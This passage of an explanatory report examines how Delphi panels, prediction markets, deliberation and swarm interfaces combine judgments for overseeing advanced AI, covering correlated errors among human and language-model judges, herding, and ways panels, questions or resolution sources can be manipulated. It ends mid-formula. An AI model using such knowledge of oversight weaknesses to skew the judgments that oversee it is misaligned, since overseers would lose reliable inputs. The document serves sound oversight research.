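# Combining human judgments to oversee advanced AI: Delphi, prediction markets, deliberation and swarm interfaces

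## What overseers of AI need judged, and how groups can judge it

Developers' safety teams, government regulators and outside evaluators oversee an AI system by deciding whether to train it further, release it, restrict it or correct it. Test results rarely settle these decisions. A test can show that a model answers hard virology questions correctly, but somebody still has to judge how much that would help a person trying to build a weapon. A judgment used to make such a decision is an oversight input. No single person can supply most of these inputs reliably, so overseers ask groups and use an aggregation mechanism to turn many people's judgments into one answer. The main candidates are Delphi panels, prediction markets, structured deliberation and real-time swarm interfaces. How well each works depends a good deal on what the group has to judge.

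### Four kinds of judgment

In July 2025 the European Union published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to meet their duties under its AI Act. Companies that sign up to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code about large-scale risks from the most advanced models, agree to make four quite different kinds of judgment.

Some of these judgments are forecasts that will resolve, meaning that a checkable outcome will eventually settle them. For example, signatories estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest "risk tier" any of their models has reached so far. Each tier is a level of dangerous capability that the company defines in advance, and the forecast can be checked by whether such a model arrives by the stated date. The chapter allows companies to draw on forecasts made jointly with other providers. CADE's *PAI Code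 of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a civil-society project's account of a meeting of the signatories, describes talks about combining the companies' estimates into one regularly updated industry view.

Signatories must also estimate the severity of harm and its probability, which nobody can observe. Suppose experts put the chance that a model enables a major biological attack within five years at 3%. Five years without an attack would be consistent with 3%, but also with 0.1% or 20%. If an attack does happen, people will still dispute whether the model enabled it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. A regulator can act on such estimates, but nobody will be able to confirm later whether 10% was right.

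Evidence is scarcer in some fields than in others. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts cyberattacks, where experts can draw on decades of breach reports and vulnerability databases, with biological attacks, where they must reason about events that have never occurred. Laboratory tests of a model don't supply the missing evidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore uses expert elicitation (structured questioning of specialists) to turn a model's test results into a risk estimate, as the nuclear power industry does.

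Overseers also need individual outputs and conduct checked, such as whether a medical answer is right or whether an activity log shows an AI agent breaking a rule. The chapter calls for tests before release and monitoring afterwards. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes a later meeting on how information about models' behaviour in real use could complement the tests. A specialist with enough time could usually find the right answer in a single case, but there are a great many cases and little time for each.

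Finally, overseers face questions of value, including how much risk is acceptable, which principles a model should follow and which requests it should refuse. No outcome will prove an answer to these correct, but one can ask who took part, what they knew and whether the people affected would accept the result. The chapter lists interviews with laypeople and community consultations among the ways to gather information about risks, but it leaves the criteria for acceptable risk to the company.

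One release decision can need all four kinds of judgment, and it helps to make them separately. A panel asked "Is this model too dangerous to release?" must estimate the probability of harm and decide how much risk is tolerable, all in one answer. If its members disagree, nobody can tell whether they disagree about the probability or about the tolerable level of risk.

### Four mechanisms

The Delphi method collects anonymous estimates in rounds. Between rounds, participants see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a variant common in work on AI risk, averages the final estimates and does not seek consensus.

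In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents is read as a probability of 30%. A trader who thinks the price is wrong can expect to profit by trading against it, which pushes the price towards that trader's view. In a prediction poll, forecasters instead state probabilities directly, and the organisers score the forecasts and combine them by formula.

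Structured deliberation is discussion under set rules on who takes part, what information they get and how the organisers record the result. Citizens' assemblies are a familiar example. Deliberation may change participants' aims as well as their beliefs, which is a reason to consider it for questions of value.

A swarm interface is software in which people push towards an answer at the same time while seeing where the group is moving. The group's answer is where the pushing settles.

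These methods differ largely in what people see of one another before they commit to a judgment. Delphi participants see nothing in the opening round, traders see a price, deliberators hear arguments and know who is making them, and swarm members watch the group move from the start. Seeing more can spread useful information, but it can also make people's mistakes more alike, so that averaging cancels out less of the error.

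### Why averaging helps

Take a quantity whose true value is 25, and three people who estimate it at 10, 20 and 60. Their mean is 30, which misses by 5, a squared error of 25. Individually they do far worse: their squared errors are 225, 25 and 1,225, or 491.7 on average. The difference between 491.7 and 25 is 466.7, and that is exactly the variance of the three estimates, the average squared distance from their own mean. This holds for any set of numbers:

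*squared error of the mean = mean individual squared error − variance of the estimates*

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) contains a three-line proof. It writes each person's error as the error of the group's mean plus that person's distance from the mean, then squares this sum and averages it over the group. The cross term vanishes because distances from a mean add up to zero, so the average squared error equals the squared error of the mean plus the average squared distance from the mean. Krogh and Vedelsby published this identity in 1994 for groups of neural networks, and it also applies to probabilities, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0.

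So the mean's squared error can never be larger than the average squared error of its members. The mean may still do worse than the best member (in the example it only ties with the person who said 20), and more disagreement does not necessarily make it more accurate. If the third person had said 90 instead of 60, the variance would have risen to 1,266.7, but the mean would have moved to 40 and its squared error would have risen to 225. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, found the same pattern in a long-running survey of professional economic forecasters, where the crowd's error tended to be larger when the estimates were more spread out.

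A group judges better when its members are accurate and make different mistakes. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to AI forecasters in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, combining five models' answers to 113 questions about world events. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, yet leaving it out of the best five-forecast team lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where a constant 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, whose forecasts closely resembled each other, lowered it by less than 0.1. Because there were so few questions and no error bars, the ranking of these effects is more trustworthy than their exact sizes.

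### Why averaging stops helping

Now suppose that all three people had read the same inflated report and each gave an estimate 20 higher, at 30, 40 and 80. The mean is 50 and its squared error is 625. The variance is still 466.7, so averaging removes as much error as before, but it doesn't reduce the 20-point mistake they all made. This is shared error, a mistake that most members of a group make in the same direction. An outsider can't detect it by looking only at how much the panel's members disagree.

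Usually people share part of their error rather than all of it. Write *s²* for the variance of one judge's error, *r* for the correlation between any two judges' errors and *n* for the number of judges. Then the variance of the average is

*s² [ r + (1 − r)/n ]*

If *r* is zero, this shrinks towards zero as the group grows, but if *r* is positive, it never falls below *r* times *s²*, however many people join. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) concluded that dependent sources are worth a smaller number of independent ones. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives that number as *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]. At a correlation of 0.3, a hundred judges are worth 100/30.7, or about 3.3, independent ones.

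| Correlation between judges' errors | 3 judges are worth | 10 judges | 100 judges | Any number, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The correlations in the table are realistic. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters and measured 0.77 among three older AI models on 568 resolved questions. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because part of the 0.77 is unavoidable when an unlikely event happens and every sensible forecaster misses in the same direction. If 0.3 is about right for human experts, going from ten panellists to a hundred adds the equivalent of about half an independent person. Recruiting one expert from a different discipline could easily help more.

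A large panel can do harm if it makes people too sure. Arbuzov gives the example of a panel of twelve whose lasting biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging their judgments cuts random, day-to-day noise to 0.29 of one member's, so the panel's verdict looks consistent. But it reduces their biases only as much as averaging 1.1 people with independent biases would.

Case-by-case checks usually end in a vote. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), majority voting works only if each judge beats chance and their errors are not highly correlated. If three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. But if a misleading case lowers each judge's accuracy to 40%, voting lowers it further, to 35%.

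Overseers who use AI judges because they are short of people may get far fewer independent judgments than the panel has members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models was worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 of roughly a thousand items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a different panel of ten was worth 3.51 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. Varying the model family or the style of the instructions did not eliminate the shared errors.

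More accurate judges also help less than they would if their errors were independent. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measures how often three judges are all wrong at once, for more and less accurate judges, both human and AI. If errors were independent, moving from the least to the most accurate judges would have cut that rate by a factor of between 2.7 and 46, depending on the task. It actually fell by a factor of between 1.6 and 3.8. For the AI models, most of the joint errors beyond the number expected from independent errors arose because some cases are hard for everybody.

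### Accuracy

The standard measure for forecasts whose outcomes become known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On Spiro's 568 questions, the pooled forecast of the users of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, scored 0.084.

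Brier scores mean little when compared across different sets of questions. When Spiro dropped the questions that the AI models had probably seen answered in their training data, the human crowd's score rose to 0.100 because the remaining questions were harder on average, not because the crowd had got worse. Two mechanisms can therefore be compared fairly only on the same questions at the same time.

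Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. To measure calibration, Spiro sorted each model's forecasts into ten bins and compared the forecasts in each bin with the share of events that came true. Gemini 1.5 Pro was off by about 15 percentage points on average and Claude Sonnet by about 8. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, though. If 30% of a set of questions resolve yes, a forecaster who answers 30% to every one is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, but the forecasts don't show which questions are more likely to resolve yes.

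For single checks, accuracy is the share of cases judged correctly, and an overseer will want to count missed problems and false alarms separately because their consequences differ. Estimates of quantities nobody can observe can't be scored directly, but organisers can score the same experts on related questions whose answers become known and hope that the skill carries over. Accuracy has no meaning for questions of value, and the mean of the participants' answers can be a position that none of them holds.

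### Herding

Herding is following other people's answers instead of one's own evidence. People can herd without being timid or reasoning poorly. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard model of herding, which is easy to apply to a review meeting. In this version, reviewers take turns saying whether an AI system is safe, and at the start it is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each reviewer has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and hears the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them.

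Ann speaks first and follows her evidence, which Bob can infer from her verdict. If his own evidence agrees, he says the same, and if it conflicts, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose both say "safe" but Carol's evidence points to "unsafe". She knows that Ann's evidence favoured "safe" and that Bob's probably did. Even counting her own evidence, "safe" has a 57% probability of being right, so if she is rational, she says "safe". The result is an information cascade, in which Carol and everyone who speaks after her say "safe" whatever their own evidence shows.

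Ann's evidence and Bob's are both wrong 9% of the time, and everyone after them then repeats their wrong verdict. Sometimes Ann is wrong and Bob's evidence is right, but his coin toss makes him repeat her verdict, which raises the chance that the first two verdicts are both wrong to 19.5%. In the long run, the group settles on the right answer about 75% of the time, hardly better than the 70% that one person manages alone. A majority vote among nine people who wrote down their verdicts privately would be right about 90% of the time.

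A cascade also makes an answer look better supported than it is, because a hundred people who agree in this way provide only as much evidence as the first one or two. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that such agreement is fragile, since one new piece of public evidence can overturn it. They also note that a speaker with slightly better information than the rest can make matters worse. If Ann is known to be a little more expert, Bob defers to her at once, and the group's answer rests on her evidence alone.

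The model implies some remedies. One is to vote in reverse order of seniority, as judges in the ancient Jewish high court did and some courts still do. Sharing evidence, rather than only verdicts, stops the loss of information. In most versions of the model, asking for a number on a continuous scale also stops it. Carol's contrary evidence might move her from 75% to 57% without changing her yes-or-no answer, and the next person can see that change. Real people may copy for other reasons, such as wanting to fit in, and these remedies do less about that.

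### Manipulability

Manipulability is how easily someone can deliberately change the group's answer. They can do this in four ways, and a safeguard against one may not protect against the others.

The most obvious way to manipulate a group's answer is for a member to report a false judgment. If ten panellists each believe that a risk is 10%, but one reports 100%, the mean rises from 10% to 19%, while the median stays at 10%. In a prediction market, a manipulator who wants to raise the estimate has to buy contracts for more than they believe the contracts are worth, which gives other traders a reason to sell.

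Choosing the panel is a less visible way to influence the result. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that panels on biological risk need weapons experts and biodefence practitioners as well as biosecurity specialists, who may not be able to judge whether an attack is realistic. In practice, panels are often made up of whoever is available. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) relied on a convenience sample of nine cybersecurity experts. Nothing suggests that anyone biased that selection, but an organiser who wanted a low risk estimate could get one by inviting experts likely to give it, and if the quantity being estimated can't be observed, no later outcome would expose the bias.

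The answer also depends on who chooses the question. Under the European code, companies define their own risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above what the model has reached, but a company can set a tier so high that even an honest panel, asked a fair question, would judge the model to be below it. The term "major attack" leaves similar room, since the probability of an attack that kills at least a hundred people is very different from that of one that kills at least a million.

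The last route is corrupting the resolution, or tampering with the outcome that settles the question. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) describes a suspected case. On Polymarket, an online prediction market, a trader staked $119 on the temperature in Paris passing the equivalent of 64 degrees Fahrenheit on April 15, and made a profit of $21,398 when a sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport recorded a sudden spike that no other station in the area picked up. Users speculated that someone had heated the sensor with a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer, the French weather service complained to the police, and Polymarket switched to a sensor at another airport. Nobody had proved tampering when the story appeared. If someone did tamper, the weak point was the sensor rather than the forecasters or the trading rules. Questions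 about AI often resolve on a developer's own announcement or published test score, which gives an interested party control over the measurement.

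## A laboratory test of meetings, Delphi and prediction markets

Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, tested the four methods on 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania. They randomly divided the students into 44 groups, eleven for each method, and nearly every group had four to six members. All the groups answered the same ten factual questions in one-hour sessions. Each question asked for a percentage and gave a related figure to start from. For example, one question stated that 4.1% of Americans were 65 or over in 1900 and asked for the percentage in 2000. The correct answer was 12.4%.

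Eight outside experts, most of whom had worked on prediction markets, forecast the result. Their combined ranking put Delphi first, markets second, nominal groups third and ordinary meetings last.

### The four procedures

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed Delphi in the 1950s. According to Graefe (2009), in *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, its first users wanted expert opinion on which American industrial targets a Soviet planner would choose. Graefe and Armstrong's groups followed a short version of the classic procedure:

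1. Each member, alone at a computer, estimates the answer to every question, gives a lower and an upper bound, and can add a comment.
2. Once everybody has answered, the software shows the group all the estimates, bounds and comments without names, along with the mean, the median and the standard deviation (a measure of spread).
3. Each member gives a second estimate, which may be the same as the first.
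4. The median of the second estimates becomes the group's answer.

*BARD* (2020), a paper on a method for group analysis, reports that most changes come in the second round and that few studies go beyond two or three rounds.

Members of a nominal group also start and end with private estimates, but in between they discuss the questions around a table. The median of their final estimates is the group's answer. Members of the ordinary meetings talked until they agreed on a figure.

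In the markets, students used play money to trade one contract per question. Each contract's payout equalled the correct percentage, so a student who thought that 12% of Americans were 65 or over would buy at any price below 12. Trading opened at the figure given in the question, and the last price was the group's answer. The software would buy or sell at any time, so nobody had to wait for a trading partner.

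### Results

| Method | Mean error (percentage points) | Questions where it beat meetings | Questions where meetings beat it | Error removed beyond a plain average of first estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 2 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 | 1 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 | 0 | 3 | 0.17 |
| Meetings | 7.21 | – | – | not measured |

Delphi had the smallest error, but the overall differences between the four methods were not statistically significant. The wins and losses in the table are the significant differences on individual questions. Seven of the thirty comparisons were significant. Chance alone would produce one or two, so some of the seven differences are probably real, but it isn't possible to tell which.

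Most of Delphi's benefit came from averaging. Its answers were 3.60 points closer to the truth than its members' typical first estimate, but simply averaging those first estimates would have removed about 3.1 points of error. The feedback and second round added the other half a point, which was the only statistically significant gain over a plain average. A significant gain was harder to detect for the markets, because only six of the eleven market groups had recorded first estimates.

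Graefe, who used the same data in his doctoral thesis, also sorted the questions by how confident students had been before they interacted. Meetings were more accurate than Delphi and markets on the three "hard" questions, where confidence was lowest, but less accurate than all three structured methods on the three "easy" ones. He suggests that when only one or two members know something useful, they need conversation to persuade the rest. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because average confidence ranged only from 2.79 to 3.46 on a seven-point scale and the "easy" questions included the two on which meetings made their largest errors.

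Participants liked the markets least, rating them worst on six of eight aspects and second worst on the other two. They rated the difficulty of taking part at 3.8 out of 7 for markets, compared with 2.7 for Delphi and 2.3 for meetings. Delphi participants were the most confident in their group's answer and meeting participants the least.

Graefe also compared students' own final answers with the result each method had produced. Students departed from the market's figure 93% of the time, compared with 74% for meetings and 73% for Delphi. Rounding may explain some of that gap, since the count includes even tiny changes and a market price is seldom a round number. But where students departed from the market, their changes raised the median error from 26% to 30% of the correct value. An overseer who adjusts a market forecast by intuition could easily lose the accuracy the market added.

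### Why the task may have disadvantaged markets

A market rewards people for knowing something that the price does not yet reflect, but hardly any of the students in this experiment had such knowledge. They drew on much the same vague general knowledge, and no news arrived during the hour to make continuous trading useful. Graefe and Armstrong contrast this with choosing a site for a shop, where one person knows about wages, another about traffic and a third about local customers. They would expect structured methods to do better on a problem like that.

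The markets were also tiny. *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups* (Green, Armstrong and Graefe, 2007), which argues for wider use of Delphi, says that Delphi needs only 5 to 20 experts, whereas the incentive to trade is weak in a market with few participants. Traders also couldn't explain their trades. A student who knew an answer could push the price towards it, but the others couldn't tell whether the move came from knowledge or a bad guess.

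For example, one question gave Africa's share of the world's population, 13.3%, and asked for the share living in Australia and Oceania. The answer key had 0.3%, but Graefe's error figures imply a median answer of about 2% from the meetings, 4% from Delphi and 5.5% from the markets. Every group had read the 13.3% figure, but only in the markets was it also the opening price, which traders had to push down.

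The methods also paid participants differently. In the other three methods, members earned more if their group was among the most accurate, so they gained by helping each other. The market paid $6, $5 and $4 to the three best traders within each group, so traders had no reason to help each other. Graefe cites several studies in which monetary rewards made little difference to accuracy, but these mostly concern whether people are paid, not whether they are paid to compete or to cooperate.

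On the other hand, conditions were more favourable to meetings than they would be in most organisations, because no student had a boss in the room. A safety team discussing a release that its managers want may well find it harder to speak freely.

### Two other comparisons

Markets did much better in an experiment reported in *Conditional Prediction Markets as Corporate Decision Support Systems* (Sprenger, Bolster and Venkateswaran, 2007). Twenty-four groups of four predicted how five unreleased mobile phones would divide the student market. Twelve groups talked and agreed on an answer, while the other twelve traded. The trading groups' answers varied much less from group to group, with an average standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points against 7.9 for the discussion groups. Their answers also correlated more closely with the benchmark, at 0.83 on average against 0.64, and their average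 error was 2.87 points, about half that of the discussion groups.

The starting prices probably account for much of this advantage. Every phone opened at $20, representing a 20% share, and the benchmark shares ran from 12.7% to 29.1%. Without any trades, the twelve markets would have agreed perfectly and missed the benchmark by only 4.9 points, about as close as the talkers came, or closer. Trading reduced that error, but the low spread between markets is weak evidence that they pool information well. The benchmark was also a survey of just 134 people, with margins of error of roughly six to eight points. The traders were allowed to talk too, so the experiment did not cleanly separate the two methods.

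A reader of *Talking Versus Trading*, a blog post about the experiment, raised another problem. Each talking group had to beat eleven others to win the prize, while a trader had to beat only three people. The longer odds may have tempted the groups to gamble on unusual answers.

The experiment's clearest lesson is that meetings tended to give poor answers when their most influential member had made a poor private estimate. Group members named that person afterwards, and Sprenger and colleagues found the pattern after setting aside one extreme case. The members' average accuracy had no significant relation to the group's accuracy. Delphi's anonymity should help when an influential member is wrong, because participants can't see who is speaking.

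Graefe's thesis also includes a field comparison on long-term questions, such as when more than 20% of all books sold would be electronic. A European foresight project put these questions to a Delphi panel of 288 people, while 18 experts and 20 students traded on five of them in two separate markets. In each market, prices had a rank correlation of 0.6 with the panel's answers, where 1 would mean the same order.

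This result is weak evidence about accuracy, because nobody could wait decades to pay the traders. Graefe paid them according to the panel's answers, so a trader who was sure the panel was wrong would have lost money by betting against it. Any market on a question that won't resolve in time has the same problem. If an expert panel settles the contracts, traders are paid to predict the panel's answers, including its mistakes.

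### Whether agreement after several rounds is evidence

Earlier experiments also favour Delphi. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, found that it beat a plain average of separate estimates in twelve studies and lost in two, with two ties. It beat ordinary meetings in five studies and lost in one, also with two ties. They found no consistent advantage over other structured methods. Graefe and Armstrong dropped two studies that did not test accuracy on quantitative questions, which left Delphi with three wins and one loss against meetings.

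The evidence that Delphi beats plain averaging is much stronger than the evidence that it beats meetings. If Delphi were no better than meetings, it would still win at least three of four decided studies 31% of the time. If it were no better than averaging, it would win at least twelve of fourteen less than 1% of the time. These tallies ignore how large each study was and how big the differences were. Rowe and Wright also warn that the typical laboratory Delphi differs from the original method in important ways.

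So final-round answers do tend to be better than first-round ones, but that doesn't make agreement among panellists evidence that they are right. In the earlier example, three people estimate a true value of 25 at 10, 20 and 60, with a mean of 30. If they see the mean and each moves halfway towards it, to 20, 25 and 45, the variance of their estimates falls by three-quarters, but the mean is still 30. If instead a comment exposes a mistake in the third person's reasoning, and only that person moves, from 60 to 45, the estimates of 10, 20 and 45 agree less than in the first case, but their mean is exactly 25.

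The group's answer improves when the people who are furthest from the correct answer change their estimates the most. Sharing reasons might cause this by showing people where they went wrong, but a general drift to the middle does not.

Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, tested whether reasons have this effect. They asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about coming events, and each person gave an answer, a reason and a confidence level. Participants then saw between 6 and 18 other answers with reasons, and could revise their own. The researchers had collected these answers beforehand and selected them so that two-thirds always disagreed with the participant. The size of the majority therefore gave no clue to the correct answer, and only the reasons could guide people towards it.

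Even in the condition with the most revision, participants changed only slightly more than one answer in ten, and the changes for the better and worse roughly cancelled out. Less confident participants were no more likely than others to change their minds, although theories of why Delphi works often assume they are. If a real panel reached agreement through changes like these, that agreement would add almost nothing to the first-round answers.

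Most participants had started with the right answer on eight of the ten questions, so random switching would have made the answers worse overall. Instead, about as many changes were improvements as were mistakes, which suggests that people who were wrong were somewhat more likely to switch. Bolger and colleagues point out that opinions usually shift more in real Delphi surveys, where most questions allow a small adjustment instead of a complete reversal.

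Participants' own explanations suggest that they revise their scores for several reasons. Fish (2020) collected 2,298 reasons that participants in three Delphi surveys gave for changing their scores. The most common, with 482 responses, was having had time to reflect. Another 424 described "vicarious thinking", or taking on other participants' perspectives, and 68% of these came from seeing other people's scores. In all three surveys, more items reached consensus in the second round. Correcting a slip after reflection adds something new, though it doesn't require a group, while changing a score because of other people's scores mostly repeats information from the first round. The final level of agreement doesn't show how much of each took place.

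Anonymity does not stop the majority from influencing panellists. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* found substantial social influence in a Delphi-like experiment with multiple-choice questions, even though participants saw only a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, draw a similar conclusion from research in social psychology. They add that a panellist's stated confidence may signal status when it should indicate expertise. Agreement reached under these pressures can rest on the evidence of very few people, as in an information cascade.

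Yet many organisers treat agreement as the goal. *Take the Power Back* (2026), a study of moderation tools for Instagram, describes Delphi as a way to build consensus in which organisers can drop items that fall short of a set level of agreement. *Towards an Understanding of Developer Experience-Driven Transparency in Software Ecosystems* (2025) reports a Delphi that ended once the spread of ratings fell below fixed limits. Such a rule makes sense for a list of priorities that everyone can accept, but it is dangerous for an estimate of risk because a panel can meet it by converging on a wrong number. The IDEA protocol avoids this problem by not seeking consensus.

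Shared error is worse, because even an honest exchange of reasons may not correct it. Green and colleagues warn that if panellists are misinformed, Delphi will "add only confidence to their ignorance". They describe a panel on economic growth in which most members thought support for higher education helped and a small minority thought it did harm. They think the organisers should have looked up the research instead of asking the panel.

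Organisers can at least find out how a panel came to agree if they keep the first-round estimates and record who changed their estimate and why. *Group-based judgmental forecasting* (Wright and Rowe, 2011) concludes that changes of opinion are most likely to be appropriate when the group is mixed and the procedure protects minority views. If several specialists from different fields revise a risk estimate after one of them points out a flaw in a test, their agreement deserves some weight. The spread of first-round estimates is a better guide to the panel's uncertainty than its final agreement if everyone moves towards the median without giving reasons.

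## Experiments on whether talking makes a crowd more accurate

Delphi depends on people learning from each other's answers, and experiments on whether larger crowds do this have had mixed results. In 2011 a team in Zurich reported that when people saw each other's estimates, their answers became more alike but the group became no more accurate. An experiment published in 2017 found that accuracy clearly improved unless one person had far more influence than the rest. In a 2018 study, groups of five who talked for a minute beat the average of more than five thousand people answering alone. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments differed in what people could tell each other, who had influence and how many separate conversations took place.

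### Seeing other people's numbers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students six questions about geography and crime, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw none of the others' answers on two of the questions, the group's average on two, and everyone's earlier estimates on two. They earned money only for answers close to the truth, so nobody gained by agreeing with the others.

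A few enormous guesses pulled the average first guess up to 838, when the true number of murders was 198. Lorenz and colleagues therefore averaged the guesses on a logarithmic scale and got 174. On that scale, a guess of half the true number is as wrong as a guess of twice the true number.

When students saw other people's answers, the spread of estimates within groups shrank sharply, but the error of the group's average did not fall significantly. The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range. Ideally, six of a group's 12 estimates would lie on each side of the truth. Feedback reduced the number on the smaller side by about one. Even so, students became more confident.

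The group's average improved slightly, mainly when students saw the plain average, but the reason may not apply to other questions. Most students had guessed too low, and the plain average happened to pull them upwards because the huge guesses had inflated it.

### What critics found in the same data

Farrell (2011) pointed out in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* that the students had individually become more accurate. This follows from the identity given earlier, because if the variance falls and the group's error stays the same, individual error must fall by the same amount.

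Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, accepted this and said they had expected it. They were concerned about a decision-maker outside the group who sees a range of confident opinions and assumes that the truth lies somewhere in the middle. Letting these students see each other's answers would not have hurt an overseer who used only the average, but it would have misled one who read the range as a measure of uncertainty.

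*The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) reanalysed the Zurich data with a different measure of error and more sensitive tests, and found that social influence had helped. But these tests compare individual participants' errors, so they support Farrell's point and don't show that the group's average improved.

Another criticism is that the experiment was too small, with only 24 group answers per condition. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, ran simulations based on the Zurich data and concluded that a real improvement could easily have gone undetected.

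### Equal networks and networks with a centre

Becker's dissertation also reports the 2017 experiment, which he ran with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar or the calories in a plate of food. Most participants belonged to networks of 40 and gave three estimates. Before the second and third, they saw the average answer of their neighbours. Everyone in a "decentralised" network had the same number of neighbours, while one randomly chosen person in a "centralised" network had many more than anyone else. A control group revised its answers without seeing anyone else's.

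In the 13 decentralised networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, much as in Zurich, but this time the group also became more accurate. Error fell by 10% for the mean estimate, 12% for the median and 23% for individuals. In the control group, individual error fell by only 3% and the group's answers did not improve.

Centralised networks lost just as much diversity but didn't reliably become more accurate, because the group followed the person at the centre. The error of the mean fell by 43% when that person's first estimate lay in the direction of the truth, and rose by 19% when it lay in the other direction. Participants didn't know the shape of their network, so they weren't following the central person because of status or charm.

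The decentralised groups improved because accurate people revised their estimates less. An accurate person is often close to the average already and has less reason to move, but the pattern was still present, though weaker, after Becker accounted for this. People who revise less pull the others towards them, and the groups improved most where revising less was most strongly correlated with accuracy. Gürçay and colleagues similarly found that the most accurate member of a group changed less than the others on 12 of 16 questions. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using such differences between people when combining their estimates.

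In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and found that the effect of a network having a centre depends on how the first estimates are distributed. The Zurich murder question shows why this might be so. Half the students guessed 170 or fewer, so a group that copied one typical member would have come much closer to the correct answer of 198 than a group that converged on the average of 838.

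### Many small conversations

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) asked 5,180 people in an auditorium general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everybody first answered alone. People then formed groups of five, discussed each question for a minute and tried to agree on an answer.

Averaging all 5,180 first answers gave 52% less error than a typical individual's answer. The average of the 280 groups' answers was about 49% more accurate than the average of the first answers. Averaging as few as four group answers, from 20 people, also beat the average of the whole crowd. Not everybody joined a group, so the two averages came from partly different people, but a smaller laboratory follow-up also favoured discussion.

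It is less clear what happened in that minute. According to Delaware Public Media, groups most often said they had "shared arguments and reasoned together", and less often that they had followed the most confident member, though people may not describe such things accurately. In *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, the psychologist Tom Stafford notes that a minute is short for a five-person discussion and says he would like another team to replicate the result. Later studies have replicated it, as Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) note in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, though one of those studies, on forecasting, shares an author with the original.

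The 2017 preprint of the auditorium study limits its claim to general-knowledge questions, where people can easily judge whether the group's choice is correct and nobody has a reason to vote strategically. A panel estimating the chance of an AI-enabled attack may not meet either condition.

### Why the results differ

The Zurich students could see that others disagreed with them, but not why. Gürçay and colleagues suspected that this was the problem, so they let groups of 8 to 10 students see each other's estimates and exchange reasons in a 90-second online chat. The second estimates were significantly more accurate than the first on 12 of 16 questions, while students working alone didn't improve on any. Gürçay and colleagues also cite a 1974 Delphi experiment in which groups given both figures and reasons did better than groups given only figures. Still, the networks of 40 improved after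 seeing only numbers, so reasons can't be essential. The kinds of comments people made in the chats explained only about 3% of the variation in accuracy between groups.

Influence seems to matter more. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, model a discussion as people repeatedly replacing their estimate with a weighted average of their own and other people's. Each person then contributes some share of the group's final mean, and the movement of that mean is

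*change in the mean = s × c × r*

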